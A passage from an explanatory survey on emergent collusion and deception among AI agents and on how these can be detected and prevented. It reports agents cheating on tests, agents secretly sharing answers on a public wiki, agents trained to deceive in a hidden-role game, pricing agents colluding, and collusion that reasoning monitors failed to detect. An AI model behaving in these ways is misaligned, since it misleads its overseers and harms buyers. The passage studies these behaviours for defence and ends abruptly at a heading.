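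That result fits a changed belief about what is allowed, in the behavioural sense that the agents acted as though someone had told them the rule did not apply. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, which also fits a changed belief. A teammate's warning had much less effect when the earlier cheat was labelled as accepted. After the warning, 82% of those agents cheated, compared with 20% when the earlier cheat had no label. Vaid also looked for the belief inside a small open model, using a measure that ran from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told that cheating was permitted. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, but the margins of error overlap.

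Some agents may instead have believed that the faulty test was correct. When the record included a note that the test was wrong, cheating by gpt-4.1 fell from 86% to 44%. An agent that takes an accepted solution as evidence of what the customer wants has misunderstood the task rather than decided that a rule no longer counts.

The joint-task game is closer to collusion, because both agents profit from each acceptance and some pairs agreed on it in writing. Even there, much of the behaviour looks like a changed belief, since agents kept accepting summaries from partners that rejected theirs and told the auditor the truth about the missing logs. But the partner had some influence. Acceptance fell from 88% to 73% for GPT-6-Luna and from 100% to 56% for Gemini when they were paired with a newcomer that followed the rule. They may have been withdrawing a favour that the newcomer did not return,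 or its example may have reminded them of the rule.

### Answers on a public wiki

In September 2026, four researchers reported that agents had been helping each other with assigned tasks, outside any experiment on collusion. According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), they found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, mostly on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents pooled research results and answers, and agents that got a question early sometimes posted an answer that others used later.

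This again harms the overseer, because a score based on a borrowed answer is weak evidence of what the agent can do. Unlike the agents in Vaid's experiments, these agents actively helped each other. It is less clear what the helpers gained, since an agent that had already answered a question got no direct benefit from posting the answer. They may have expected others to return the favour, or may have treated the other agents as colleagues on a shared job. The researchers could see only the public posts, not the agents' reasoning, and could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. If the tasks were part of training, borrowed answers could have earned reward and made the behaviour more common.

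OpenAI first replied that it had not had a chance to review the report. A day later, it confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). According to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026), the company classed the incident as misalignment, a failure to follow human intentions, and said that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. On 16 September it published a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

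## What makes the behaviour emergent rather than trained or instructed?

Suppose that a seller's program tells a buyer that only one item is left when there are forty. The false claim could have any of four sources:

- A reward for the behaviour itself. The firm trained the program with a bonus for every buyer who believed that stock was low.
- Examples. The program learned from recorded sales calls in which people made the same claim.
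- An instruction or hint. The prompt told the program to create a sense of urgency.
- Another reward that the behaviour happens to serve. The firm rewarded only profit, and buyers who think that stock is low pay more.

In the strict sense, a claim is emergent only if it came from the reward for profit. *AI Deception* uses the word more broadly. It contrasts emergent deception with programmed deception, where designers make misleading others part of the objective, and its emergent category includes deception that a model learns by imitating its training data. The broad usage suits a survey of risks because designers may not intend the deception, whether a model learns it by imitation or by discovering that lying is profitable. But these two causes need different remedies.

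An agent's behaviour often has more than one source. Facebook's negotiating agents were trained first to imitate people and then to score highly, so either stage could have produced their feigned interest. Byrd's spoofing program is a much clearer case of emergence, because it had no examples to copy and no reward for spoofing.

A high price can be emergent whether or not punishment enforces it. Q-learning sellers can keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts or because their estimates are out of date. In both cases, nobody rewarded, demonstrated or requested the high price itself.

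### What language models already know

Language models are trained on text about cartels and bluffing, so an experimenter can't claim that their training contained no examples. Their collusion or deception can still count as emergent under the strict definition, which excludes only behaviour that somebody demonstrated for the task. However, it is often hard to tell whether a model is pursuing profit or repeating what sellers do in its training text.

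A model's earlier training also limits what later training can teach it. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. For example, if a training method compares eight attempts at a time, a strategy the model uses in 10% of its attempts will appear in 57% of these groups, but one it uses in 0.1% will appear in only 0.8%. Training can strengthen only the strategies that appear, which is largely why Tran and Yu's models learned to match a cheater's price cuts but not to fight price wars.

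Models that only follow a prompt are harder to classify, because no reward has changed their weights and their objective comes from an instruction, such as to maximise profit. It seems reasonable to call their collusion emergent if it depends on the payoffs. However, some of Lee's Gemini sellers kept their opening price throughout, even though it was above the price that would maximise a cartel's profit. A habit learned from text explains this better than the pursuit of profit does.

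### Agents rewarded for misleading others

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) rewarded deception directly. The main version of their game has six soldiers on a grid: four blue, one green and one red. The blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. The red soldier must find and shoot the general. The green soldier earns points by harvesting trees. Only the red soldier can see which team the others belong to, so the blue soldiers don't know who their teammates are. The soldiers can move and shoot but can't talk, so they can mislead each other only through their actions.

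The researchers gave red a bonus for actions that would make other soldiers less likely to think it was red. They calculated the bonus from a ratio called the Bayes factor:

ρ = (chance that a red soldier would act this way) ÷ (average chance that a soldier of any team would)

The average weights each team by the observer's current belief that the soldier belongs to it. The observer's new belief that the soldier is red is the current belief multiplied by ρ, and the bonus is −log ρ. The bonus is positive if the action lowers the observer's suspicion and negative if the action raises it.

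Suppose that a blue soldier starts with the odds implied by the team sizes, so it gives any other soldier a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. The other probabilities in this example are invented:

| Action | If red | If green | If blue | Weighted average | ρ | New belief that the soldier is red | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 3.57 | 71% | −1.27 |
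| Walk to a tree | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 10% | +0.69 |

How suspicious an action looks also depends on what the observer knows. A shot at the general gives red away if blue knows that red can see the general, but perhaps not if blue doesn't know the general is there. Each agent therefore had a second neural network that learned to predict what the other agents expected of it. The researchers needed this network only to calculate the bonus and discarded it after training.

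Eight sets of agents each trained for 300 million interactions. In four sets, red received the bonus, which made up about a quarter of its reward, and in the other four no agent received it.

At the end of training, blue soldiers assigned an average probability of 0.617 to each soldier's true team when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it did not. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that blue would have scored 0.659 by knowing only the team sizes, and conclude that red's deception left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the 95% margin of error around 0.617 is 0.08, so the true value could be above 0.659. The 0.659 benchmark is also hard to reproduce, since the team sizes in the main version of the game seem to imply a score of about 0.45. The difference between the results with and without the bonus is in the expected direction,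 but their margins of error overlap.

The bonus also helped red win somewhat more often. Red scored 10 for killing the general, 5 if time ran out and −10 if blue rescued him. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, which implies that its loss rate fell from 91–94% to 81–86%.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be worth little to red in this game, or that an effective deceptive strategy is hard to learn. Difficulty is probably at least part of the reason, because the bonus raised red's score in the game itself, and agents without the bonus could have gained in the same way if they had found the strategy.

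Green, however, became increasingly deceptive without any bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was pretending to be green, so green had to avoid looking green to survive blue's attacks. If so, green's deception was emergent, but when red had the bonus, green was responding to deception that the researchers had trained.

### When the observer's beliefs are part of the objective

Researchers call this general approach deceptive reinforcement learning. *AI Deception* describes a formal version in which an observer tries to infer from the agent's behaviour which of several candidate goals is its real one. The agent's reward depends both on how well it does its task and on what the observer believes.

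Such an agent can hide its goal or fake another one. Suppose a robot has to reach one of two depots, both eight steps ahead, one three steps to the left and the other three steps to the right. Its real destination is the one on the left. If it walks eight steps straight ahead and then three to the left, it takes the shortest possible route, 11 steps, and the observer can't tell which depot it is heading for until the ninth step. The survey calls this dissimulation. The robot could also walk to the depot on the right and then cross to the left, which the survey calls simulation. This takes 17 steps, six more than the shortest route, but gives the observer a false belief instead of leaving it uncertain.

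According to the survey, strategies that agents learned in this way have deceived people as well as programs. This is evidence that training can produce deception when the objective directly rewards it, but not that rewarding profit or winning would do the same. Agents built to deceive are still useful for studying emergence, because they show what deception looks like in a particular game.

### Tests that separate the sources

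Six changes to an experiment help to identify where a behaviour came from:

- Remove the incentive. If the behaviour appears even when it doesn't pay, examples or instructions probably explain it. Researchers should remove the incentive from the start, because agents can keep a habit after the reward stops, as Cahyono's did.
- Remove foresight by making an agent value only its current profit. If its price stays just as high, the threat of punishment is not what keeps it high. The test is less useful for deception, since a bluff can pay within a single hand.
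- Remove the rival. In the simplified trading example with invented numbers, a lone trader would earn most by buying 5 units, while each member of a two-trader cartel would buy 2.5. A trader that orders the same amount in both situations is therefore not colluding. Tran and Yu varied the number of traders from one to five.
- Vary the wording of the prompt without changing the profits. If the behaviour changes a lot, the wording is part of its cause.
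- Compare the agent with one that somebody told to collude or deceive. This also reveals whether the experiment could have detected the behaviour at all.
- Introduce new partners. If the behaviour stops, it may have depended on an understanding between two particular agents. If it continues, the agent has probably learned something more general.

The table applies one test to each of six cases:

| Case | Test | Evidence | Likely explanation |
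|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning sellers (Calvano and colleagues) | Remove foresight | The profit index fell from 0.85 to 0.16 as the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35 | Emergent collusion |
| Language models trained as traders (Tran and Yu) | Remove the rival | The model placed the same orders when it was the only informed trader | A number copied from the prompt, not collusion |
| GPT-4 sellers (Fish and colleagues) | Vary the wording | Prices exceeded the Nash level under both sets of instructions but were clearly higher under one | Partly the prompt |
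| Q-learning trader (Byrd) | Compare with a scripted spoofer | A detector trained on the spoofer gave the learner an average score of 0.755 out of 1 | Emergent deception |
| Agents that accepted work without full logs (Cahyono) | Introduce new partners | Agents that kept their memories often accepted work from partners whose memories were wiped | A general habit that began with a reward |
| Red soldiers (Aitchison and colleagues) | Remove the incentive | Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus | A reward for deception |

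None of these tests rules out the influence of a language model's training text. That would require training a model on text without any cartels, bluffs or lies, which would be expensive, and the filtering would probably be incomplete. Q-learners can learn to collude without any training text, but a language model that colludes may still be drawing on its own. Combining tests gives stronger evidence. If a model's prices stay high when the prompt is reworded but fall when high prices are no longer profitable, the pursuit of profit is a better explanation than a phrase in the prompt.

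### Did anything emerge?

One objection to calling collusion emergent is that rewarding agents for profit already rewards collusion, so an owner who trains them this way and gets a high price has got the behaviour they rewarded.

But the owners rewarded each seller for its own profit, not for the sellers' joint profit, and a seller can raise its own profit in the short run by undercutting. With the same reward, Deng and colleagues' PPO sellers stayed close to the Nash price while many Q-learners colluded. The reward makes collusion possible and sometimes profitable, but it doesn't specify collusion. If the owners had rewarded each seller for the two sellers' combined profit, the objection would be correct.

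It is also largely correct when the reward makes one behaviour best whatever the other agents do. If a company pays two reviewers for every piece of work that passes, it has in effect paid them to approve faulty work. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example, in which a program earned points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game and learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

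In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a common reason for such mistakes. People often write reward functions that combine what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. For instance, a firm that wants long-term profit might also reward its pricing program for keeping prices stable. The program could then avoid price cuts because of that reward, even if the firm never thought about collusion. Judging whether a behaviour is emergent therefore requires looking at the exact reward, not just the designer's goal.

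Another objection is that "emergent" only means the designers were surprised. An economist who knows the theory of repeated games might expect the high prices that surprise a programmer, and it would be odd if the behaviour were emergent for one of them and not the other.

The strict definition avoids this problem because it depends on what caused the behaviour, not on what anyone expected. Byrd had already confirmed that spoofing made money in the simulated market, so it was not surprising that a learning program discovered it. The spoofing was still emergent, because the designers did not specify it in the reward. Behaviour that designers trained or requested can also surprise them. When Tran and Yu added a reference price to the prompt, most of their models opened at exactly that price. Some readers might not have predicted this, but it came from a hint in the prompt.

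The objection identifies a weakness in the word "emergent". Calling profit "another objective" assumes that profit and collusion are separate, but a detailed enough description of the best way to make a profit might include collusion. In the bluffing game, for example, any bettor that plays the equilibrium must bluff. Its bluffing is emergent, but anyone who solves the game can predict it. The term is therefore useful for describing where a behaviour came from, but an emergent behaviour isn't necessarily hard to predict or explain.

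### Could varied training produce general reward-seeking?

A seller that learns a pricing habit in one market may not use it elsewhere, but an agent that has learned to work out what earns a high score, and then to pursue it, could collude in a market it was never trained on.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes such reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model seeks reward when it reasons about what would earn a high score and acts on that reasoning. The boat hacked its reward without any concept of reward, whereas a reward-seeking programmer might consider cheating on a test, conclude that a grader would notice, and do the work properly. Meinke worries that such a model behaves well under supervision but may stop once it expects graders to be absent or easy to fool.

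*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Meinke and others, Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

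A simple calculation makes the prediction plausible. Suppose a developer can run 12,000 practice attempts. If they all take place in one market, a trick that works only in that market could be practised 12,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 1,000 tasks, a trick specific to one task could be practised only 12 times, but a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards could still be useful in all 12,000 attempts.

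*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same question, identifies three quantities that matter: how much better reward-seeking performs at first, how quickly the agent gets better at it, and how well improvement in one environment carries over to others. In its simulations, a large enough variety of environments could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was initially rare. The rarer it was, the more environments this took.

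That result depends on assumptions that may not hold. The simulations assume that reward-seeking performs better on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills, and that getting better at a task directly does not improve reward-seeking performance. One reader of the post suggested that the model should also include the effort needed to develop a skill, because if reward-seeking relies on the same task-specific skills, an agent might do better to develop those skills further. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also works across many tasks without being reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour general abilities without making a model seek reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a focus on reward alone misses similar motivations that may be at least as plausible.

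The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI which found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. The researchers took versions of a model from different stages of training, taught each one what its grader liked and what somebody else liked, and tracked which it tried to please. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differed, so both results may be right. Neither study tested whether variety in training was the cause.

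If some models do seek reward in general, it becomes harder to test them by removing the incentive. A seller might collude because it believes somebody is scoring its profit, even if nobody is, or refuse to join a cartel because it expects a penalty, as Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes did. Experimenters would have to vary both the scoring and what the agent believes about it.

### What the source changes

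The source of a behaviour affects who is responsible for it. A firm that rewards its program for misleading buyers, or instructs it to do so, has chosen the deception. If the program learned the deception from recorded calls, the people who selected the recordings share the responsibility. When the behaviour is emergent, nobody chose it, so responsibility depends more on whether the firm could have foreseen it and what the firm did to check for it. Experiments published over many years have found that sellers rewarded for profit learned to charge high prices, so a firm would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this.

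The source of the behaviour also affects which remedy is likely to work. A designer can remove a bonus for deception before training, and a firm can rewrite a prompt within minutes. Behaviour that a model learned from examples can be much harder to remove. *AI Deception* notes that researchers have deliberately trained models to behave deceptively when a trigger appears, and that current methods struggle to remove this behaviour afterwards.

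Emergent behaviour may return after any of these changes if it still increases the agent's reward. The survey suggests supervising each step of an agent's work instead of rewarding only the result, and basing rewards on facts that a computer can check. Checking facts could discourage a bidder from lying about its costs if someone compares its claims with its records. It would not discourage a cartel in the same way, because the profit from a high price is real and a program can already measure it exactly. To remove the incentive to collude, the designer would have to make collusion less profitable or reward something other than the seller's profit.

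## Has it been found in real markets, and can it be detected and prevented?

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied these stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time since August 2013, so the researchers could follow each station's prices, but they could not see which stations used the software.

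The researchers inferred adoption from changes in stations' behaviour, a method that two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in a shorter article with the same title. For each station, the team measured how many times a day it changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes, how strongly it reacted to crude oil price shocks, and how strongly it reacted to local weather shocks. They used a statistical test to find the week in which each measure changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of the four measures changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

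Comparing adopters directly with other stations would be misleading, because a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office may subsidise software for its stations, and its decision should have little to do with the circumstances of any one of them. Estimated this way, adoption raised margins by about 15%. (The margin is the gap between the retail and the wholesale price.)

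Results from small markets suggest that the higher margins did not come simply from software that predicts demand well. Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins at stations with no competitor nearby, which could profit from better predictions but have nobody to collude with. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted the software but did not rise when only some did, although better predictions would have helped a lone adopter too.

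An earlier draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) gives more detail on postcodes with exactly two stations. Where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing, the average price rose by 4 cents per litre. Where only one did, neither prices nor margins changed. Margins started to rise about a year after both stations had adopted it. Each station also became more likely to respond to its rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. This behaviour looks more like that of a conventional cartel than that of Q-learning sellers, which started price wars after rises as well as cuts.

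### What the petrol data cannot show

The year-long delay is consistent with the programs slowly learning to collude, but managers may also have needed a year to trust the software, or the suppliers may have updated it. Nobody outside the companies has seen the code. A fixed rule to match every price cut at once would produce much the same pattern without any learning, because a station gains little from a cut that its rival matches within minutes.

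The way the researchers identified adopters also weakens some of the evidence. One of the four habits was a quick response to rivals' price changes, so adopters should respond quickly to price cuts almost by definition, though that doesn't explain why they reacted differently to cuts and rises. The brand-based prediction is also weakened because a head office that introduced software might have changed its pricing policy at the same time.

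The estimates changed between versions. The 2021 draft used three habits instead of four, classed about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated the average rise in margins at 9%. The more important result, the comparison between market types, held up in both versions.

Researchers cannot force a German petrol station to cut its price and then watch how its rival responds, as they can with simulated sellers. The study is therefore good evidence that software weakened competition, but much weaker evidence that programs learned to punish each other. It also does not show whether neighbouring stations bought their software from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software to find out.

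### Shared software is a different problem

If rivals use the same supplier's program and it pools their data, the supplier can coordinate their prices even if the rivals never contact each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. The best-known example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025), the US Department of Justice alleged that the software let landlords share sensitive rent data and align their rents. Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023. Hotel operators in Las Vegas faced a similar case over alleged coordination through software called Rainmaker.

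The simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues had no such hub and saw only public prices and their own profits. The buyer may pay the same high price in either case, but shared software leaves contracts and data transfers that an investigator can trace, while two separate learners leave no comparable evidence. An authority can also end coordination through shared software by stopping the flow of private data.

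### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. Neither rule stops a firm from watching its rivals' public prices and responding to them. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Clark and Ershov point out that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own therefore breaks no competition statute in most countries, even if prices then rise.

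Courts look for communication between firms because high prices have many causes and courts can't read the pricing rule in a manager's head. The second reason is weaker for software, because an investigator can read or run a program. Some economists, including Harrington, have therefore proposed banning certain pricing rules, such as those that punish a rival for undercutting.

Recent measures in the United States mostly address shared software:

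- In a joint statement in March 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice said that hotel companies "cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust laws".
- In November 2025, the Department of Justice proposed a settlement under which RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' current private data to set rents. RealPage may train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old.
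- New York passed a law in October 2025 against setting residential rents with software that coordinates landlords' prices.
- California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also makes it easier to start a case, because a plaintiff no longer has to rule out that the firms acted independently.

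California's law defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. The definition would not cover two firms with separately built programs, and even firms with the same program break this prohibition only if they have agreed to restrain trade. The FTC, by contrast, can in principle act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement. It has used that power against Amazon, alleging that the company's algorithm raised prices where it predicted that rivals would raise theirs too.

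Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is still liable for illegal pricing even if an algorithm set the price. The guidelines do not make tacit collusion illegal. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested two further steps if evidence of harm accumulated. A firm already caught in an infringement would have to prove that its algorithm had not contributed, and software suppliers could share the liability.

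### Price screens

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) examines whether measures developed against human collusion can also work on AI agents. One such measure is to offer leniency to cartel members who confess, which is often how authorities discover human cartels. Leniency seems poorly suited to tacit collusion by software, because a firm may not know that its program is colluding and so can't confess.

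A price screen is a statistical check on market data for suspicious patterns, such as prices that barely move, and it does not depend on a confession. The market-division experiment in *Institutional AI* applies a similar screen to the firms' output of its two goods. It uses fixed thresholds to flag firms that change output together, keep their output unusually similar for several rounds, dominate one good or specialise heavily.

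Screens are cheap to run and can cover a whole market, but they use only outcomes, and the same outcome can be competitive or collusive. In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, a shared price of 1.78 is far above the competitive level if each unit costs 1, but it is the competitive price if each unit costs 1.35. A regulator who misjudges costs by that much could accuse innocent firms or clear a cartel. It is also hard to tell from prices alone why they are high. Tran and Yu's statistical analysis of price records could not distinguish a pair of sellers that would punish undercutting from a pair that would not.

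### Audits for missed profit

Hartline and co-authors propose testing each seller separately for swap regret, the extra profit it would have made by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. An auditor would estimate this from the seller's records of prices, sales and costs.

Suppose both sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 per period. With its rival's price held at 1.78, either seller could have earned about 0.355 by charging 1.58. Each therefore passed up about 10% more profit in every period and would fail an audit that checks whether a seller could have earned more at a different price. If both had charged the Nash price, neither could have earned more by changing its own price, so both would pass. The auditor doesn't need to know the Nash price or find any communication between the sellers.

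The audit needs the seller's true costs, because a seller that reported a unit cost of 1.35 instead of 1 would appear to be charging exactly the right price at 1.78. The auditor also needs evidence about prices the seller did not choose, and a program that has charged 1.78 for months provides almost none. A firm that wanted to pass would have to vary its prices deliberately and keep the records, and it would lose some profit by doing so. Swap regret can come from incompetence as well as collusion, so the audit is a poor basis for a fine, though it may suit a regulator whose aim is lower prices. A regulator could avoid audits by requiring learning rules that provably cannot sustain high prices, but it would then have to verify which rule each firm uses.

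### Reading what the models write

Language models can write out their reasoning before they choose a price, so reading that reasoning may be a simpler check. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested how faithful nine models' reasoning is, meaning how closely it matches their behaviour. Two copies of each model set prices for 300 rounds in the market used by Calvano and colleagues, with 6 to 10 runs per model. Lee and Park measured faithfulness in two ways.

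Structural faithfulness measures how closely the causal claims in the reasoning match the predictive links in the data. Another language model listed the claims, such as that a rival's price affects the seller's own, and statistical tests identified which quantities helped to predict which others. A score of 1 means the two sets of links were identical.

Intent faithfulness compares a seller's reasoning with its prices. Lee and Park classed the reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classed a price as competitive if it was clearly below the rival's last price and cooperative if it was clearly above. The score measures how far the mix of reasoning labels differs from the mix of price labels, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), so a low score means that the model was open about whether it was competing or cooperating.

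| Model | Profit index | Structural faithfulness | Gap between stated and actual posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
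| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Structural faithfulness, or how accurately a model explained what drove prices, did not predict collusion. GPT-5 scored highest and still earned well above the competitive level, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most profitable model, had one of the lowest scores. The three commercial models also stayed above the Nash level in markets with three sellers, with profit indices between 0.19 and 0.36.

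The paper concludes that monitoring written reasoning is not enough of a safeguard on its own. Its results support the narrower conclusion that a regulator can't find colluding models by looking for unfaithful reasoning. The gap in posture was generally smallest for the most profitable models (rank correlation −0.80). The two Claude models said they were cooperating and then did so, which anyone reading their reasoning could have noticed. The study did not test how many collusive runs a reader would have caught.

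The profit scores for the two-seller market are all too high if they were calculated from the figures in the paper's appendix. The appendix gives profits per seller of 0.183 under competition and 0.316 under monopoly, but the demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. The understated monopoly profit would explain how Sonnet averaged 1.04 with one of the two prompts, which is more than a monopoly can earn. Correcting the figures would not change the ranking of the models. Sonnet's low structural score may also be misleading, because statistical tests find few links between prices that hardly change.

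*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) has stronger evidence that collusion can leave no trace in the reasoning. Its experiments used a small, 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers replayed short stretches of past games to find the moments that most raised or lowered later profits. They used the model's internal activity at those moments to calculate a direction that separates collusive from competitive pricing. Adding this direction to the model's activity as it wrote raised the profit index to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the index to 0.01. Another copy of the model, asked how likely the reasoning was to be collusive, gave estimates between 32% and 34% throughout. None of seven models used as judges tracked the change in behaviour.

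That demonstration involved tampering with a model's internals, so it doesn't establish how often unmodified models collude without writing about it. But it does mean that written reasoning that doesn't mention collusion is only weak evidence that a model isn't colluding, especially if the firm controls the model.

The firm's own prompt may be no more revealing. Jain and Kiran had two Gemini agents produce two goods for ten rounds. The agents divided the market completely after two rounds when the prompt was about efficient production, but only partly after five when it was about dominating the competitor. The test was very small, but a regulator searching the prompts for suspicious words would have flagged the one that led to less market division.

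### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

The simplest way to prevent collusion is to tell the models not to do it, but experimental results are mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction pushed GPT-5-mini's prices almost down to cost. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the same kind of instruction raised the small DeepSeek model's average price from 1.67 to 1.90. Its profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.19 because the sellers charged so much that they lost sales, which left both buyers and sellers worse off. A regulator who looked only at profits would have concluded that the instruction worked. GPT-5.4 responded better to the same instruction.

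Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning with two measures that change the market itself. The sellers were pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the set-up of Fish and colleagues, with the same two sets of instructions, of which only the second mentioned that lower prices win sales. Garra ran seven markets of 300 periods for each combination:

| Measure | Price index, first instructions | Runs above the Nash price (of 7) | Price index, second instructions |
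|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 | −0.17 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 | 6 | −0.04 |
| Damages for overcharging | 0.08 | 3 | −0.09 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 | −0.57 |

The damages follow a model of antitrust enforcement by Harrington. In each period, the regulator subtracts an amount from what the seller earns:

profit the seller sees = profit − (chance of detection × accumulated overcharge)

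The chance of detection rises with the average market price, and the overcharge accumulates as long as a seller stays above the Nash price, so a brief high price costs the seller much less than a persistent one. The agents never learned the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they suspected a regulator. Under the first instructions, the deductions averaged less than 5% of profit in the final 50 periods, yet prices came close to the competitive level.

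The formula is hard to apply because it uses the Nash and monopoly prices, which a real regulator would have to estimate. With bad estimates, the regulator would fine firms for raising prices to cover legitimate cost increases.

The third seller charged random prices centred on the old Nash price of 1.47. With that seller present, the competitive price falls to about 1.38, and both agents priced below that. Adding the seller had the largest effect, but any new competitor would produce part of it. Somebody would also have to own the extra firm and supply real goods, and prices below the competitive level could drive other sellers out. All these figures are rough because they come from one model and seven runs per condition. Mixing models from different companies has lowered prices in some experiments but not in others.

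### Public rules with sanctions

In *Institutional AI*, firms face a published set of rules and penalties. A firm that triggers the detector moves from good standing to a warning, then to a fine and finally to suspension. A suspended firm can't produce, usually for about five rounds. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%. A firm can return to good standing, for instance by earning credits for rounds in which the market looks healthier. Both firms see notices about their status every round.

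The reasoning behind the penalties is that the chance of a penalty (p) times its cost (S) must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If a firm earns 10 per period by colluding and 6 by competing, the gain is 4, so a penalty with a one-in-four chance has to cost at least 16.

Severe market division appeared in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with a written ban and 6% with the sanctions, with 90 runs in each condition. The effect was in the same direction for all six combinations of models.

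However, the study measures collusion by specialisation and concentration, the same two quantities the detector penalises. Firms that learned to keep both low would score well even if buyers got no better price. The firms also have different costs, so some specialisation is efficient, and fining it could raise production costs. The rules did not deter all violations either, since the system issued 427 fines and enforcement was needed in 81 of the 90 runs.

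Who sets the fine may matter as much as its size. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, another copy of the pricing model acted as a warden and imposed fines at its discretion, but the profit index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39.

### When the cure for one problem resembles another

Preventing collusion can conflict with keeping a market stable. In the price wars that Karten and colleagues simulated, 87% of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt when each customer compared three of the five sellers. Instructing all five to keep their prices above cost and not follow competitors' price cuts ("DO NOT FOLLOW THEM DOWN") reduced bankruptcies to 7%.

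A competition authority would be alarmed to find that five rivals had the same instruction to hold their prices. Prices in the stable markets ranged from about 1.5 to 2.7 times the unit cost, but the study has no competitive benchmark for judging how much of that was excessive. The instruction also failed when customers could compare all five sellers, and at least 65% of firms went bankrupt.

The same researchers tested a defence against deception. One operator ran several seller accounts that advertised bad cars as good ones, and replaced an account when its rating fell too low. The researchers had built this fraud into the market, so it was not emergent. After reinforcement learning, a buyer based on a 9-billion-parameter model recognised 92% of the fake listings, up from 88%. But it also became so cautious that it bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time, so honest sellers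 would lose sales in a market full of such buyers.

### Certifying models by their behaviour

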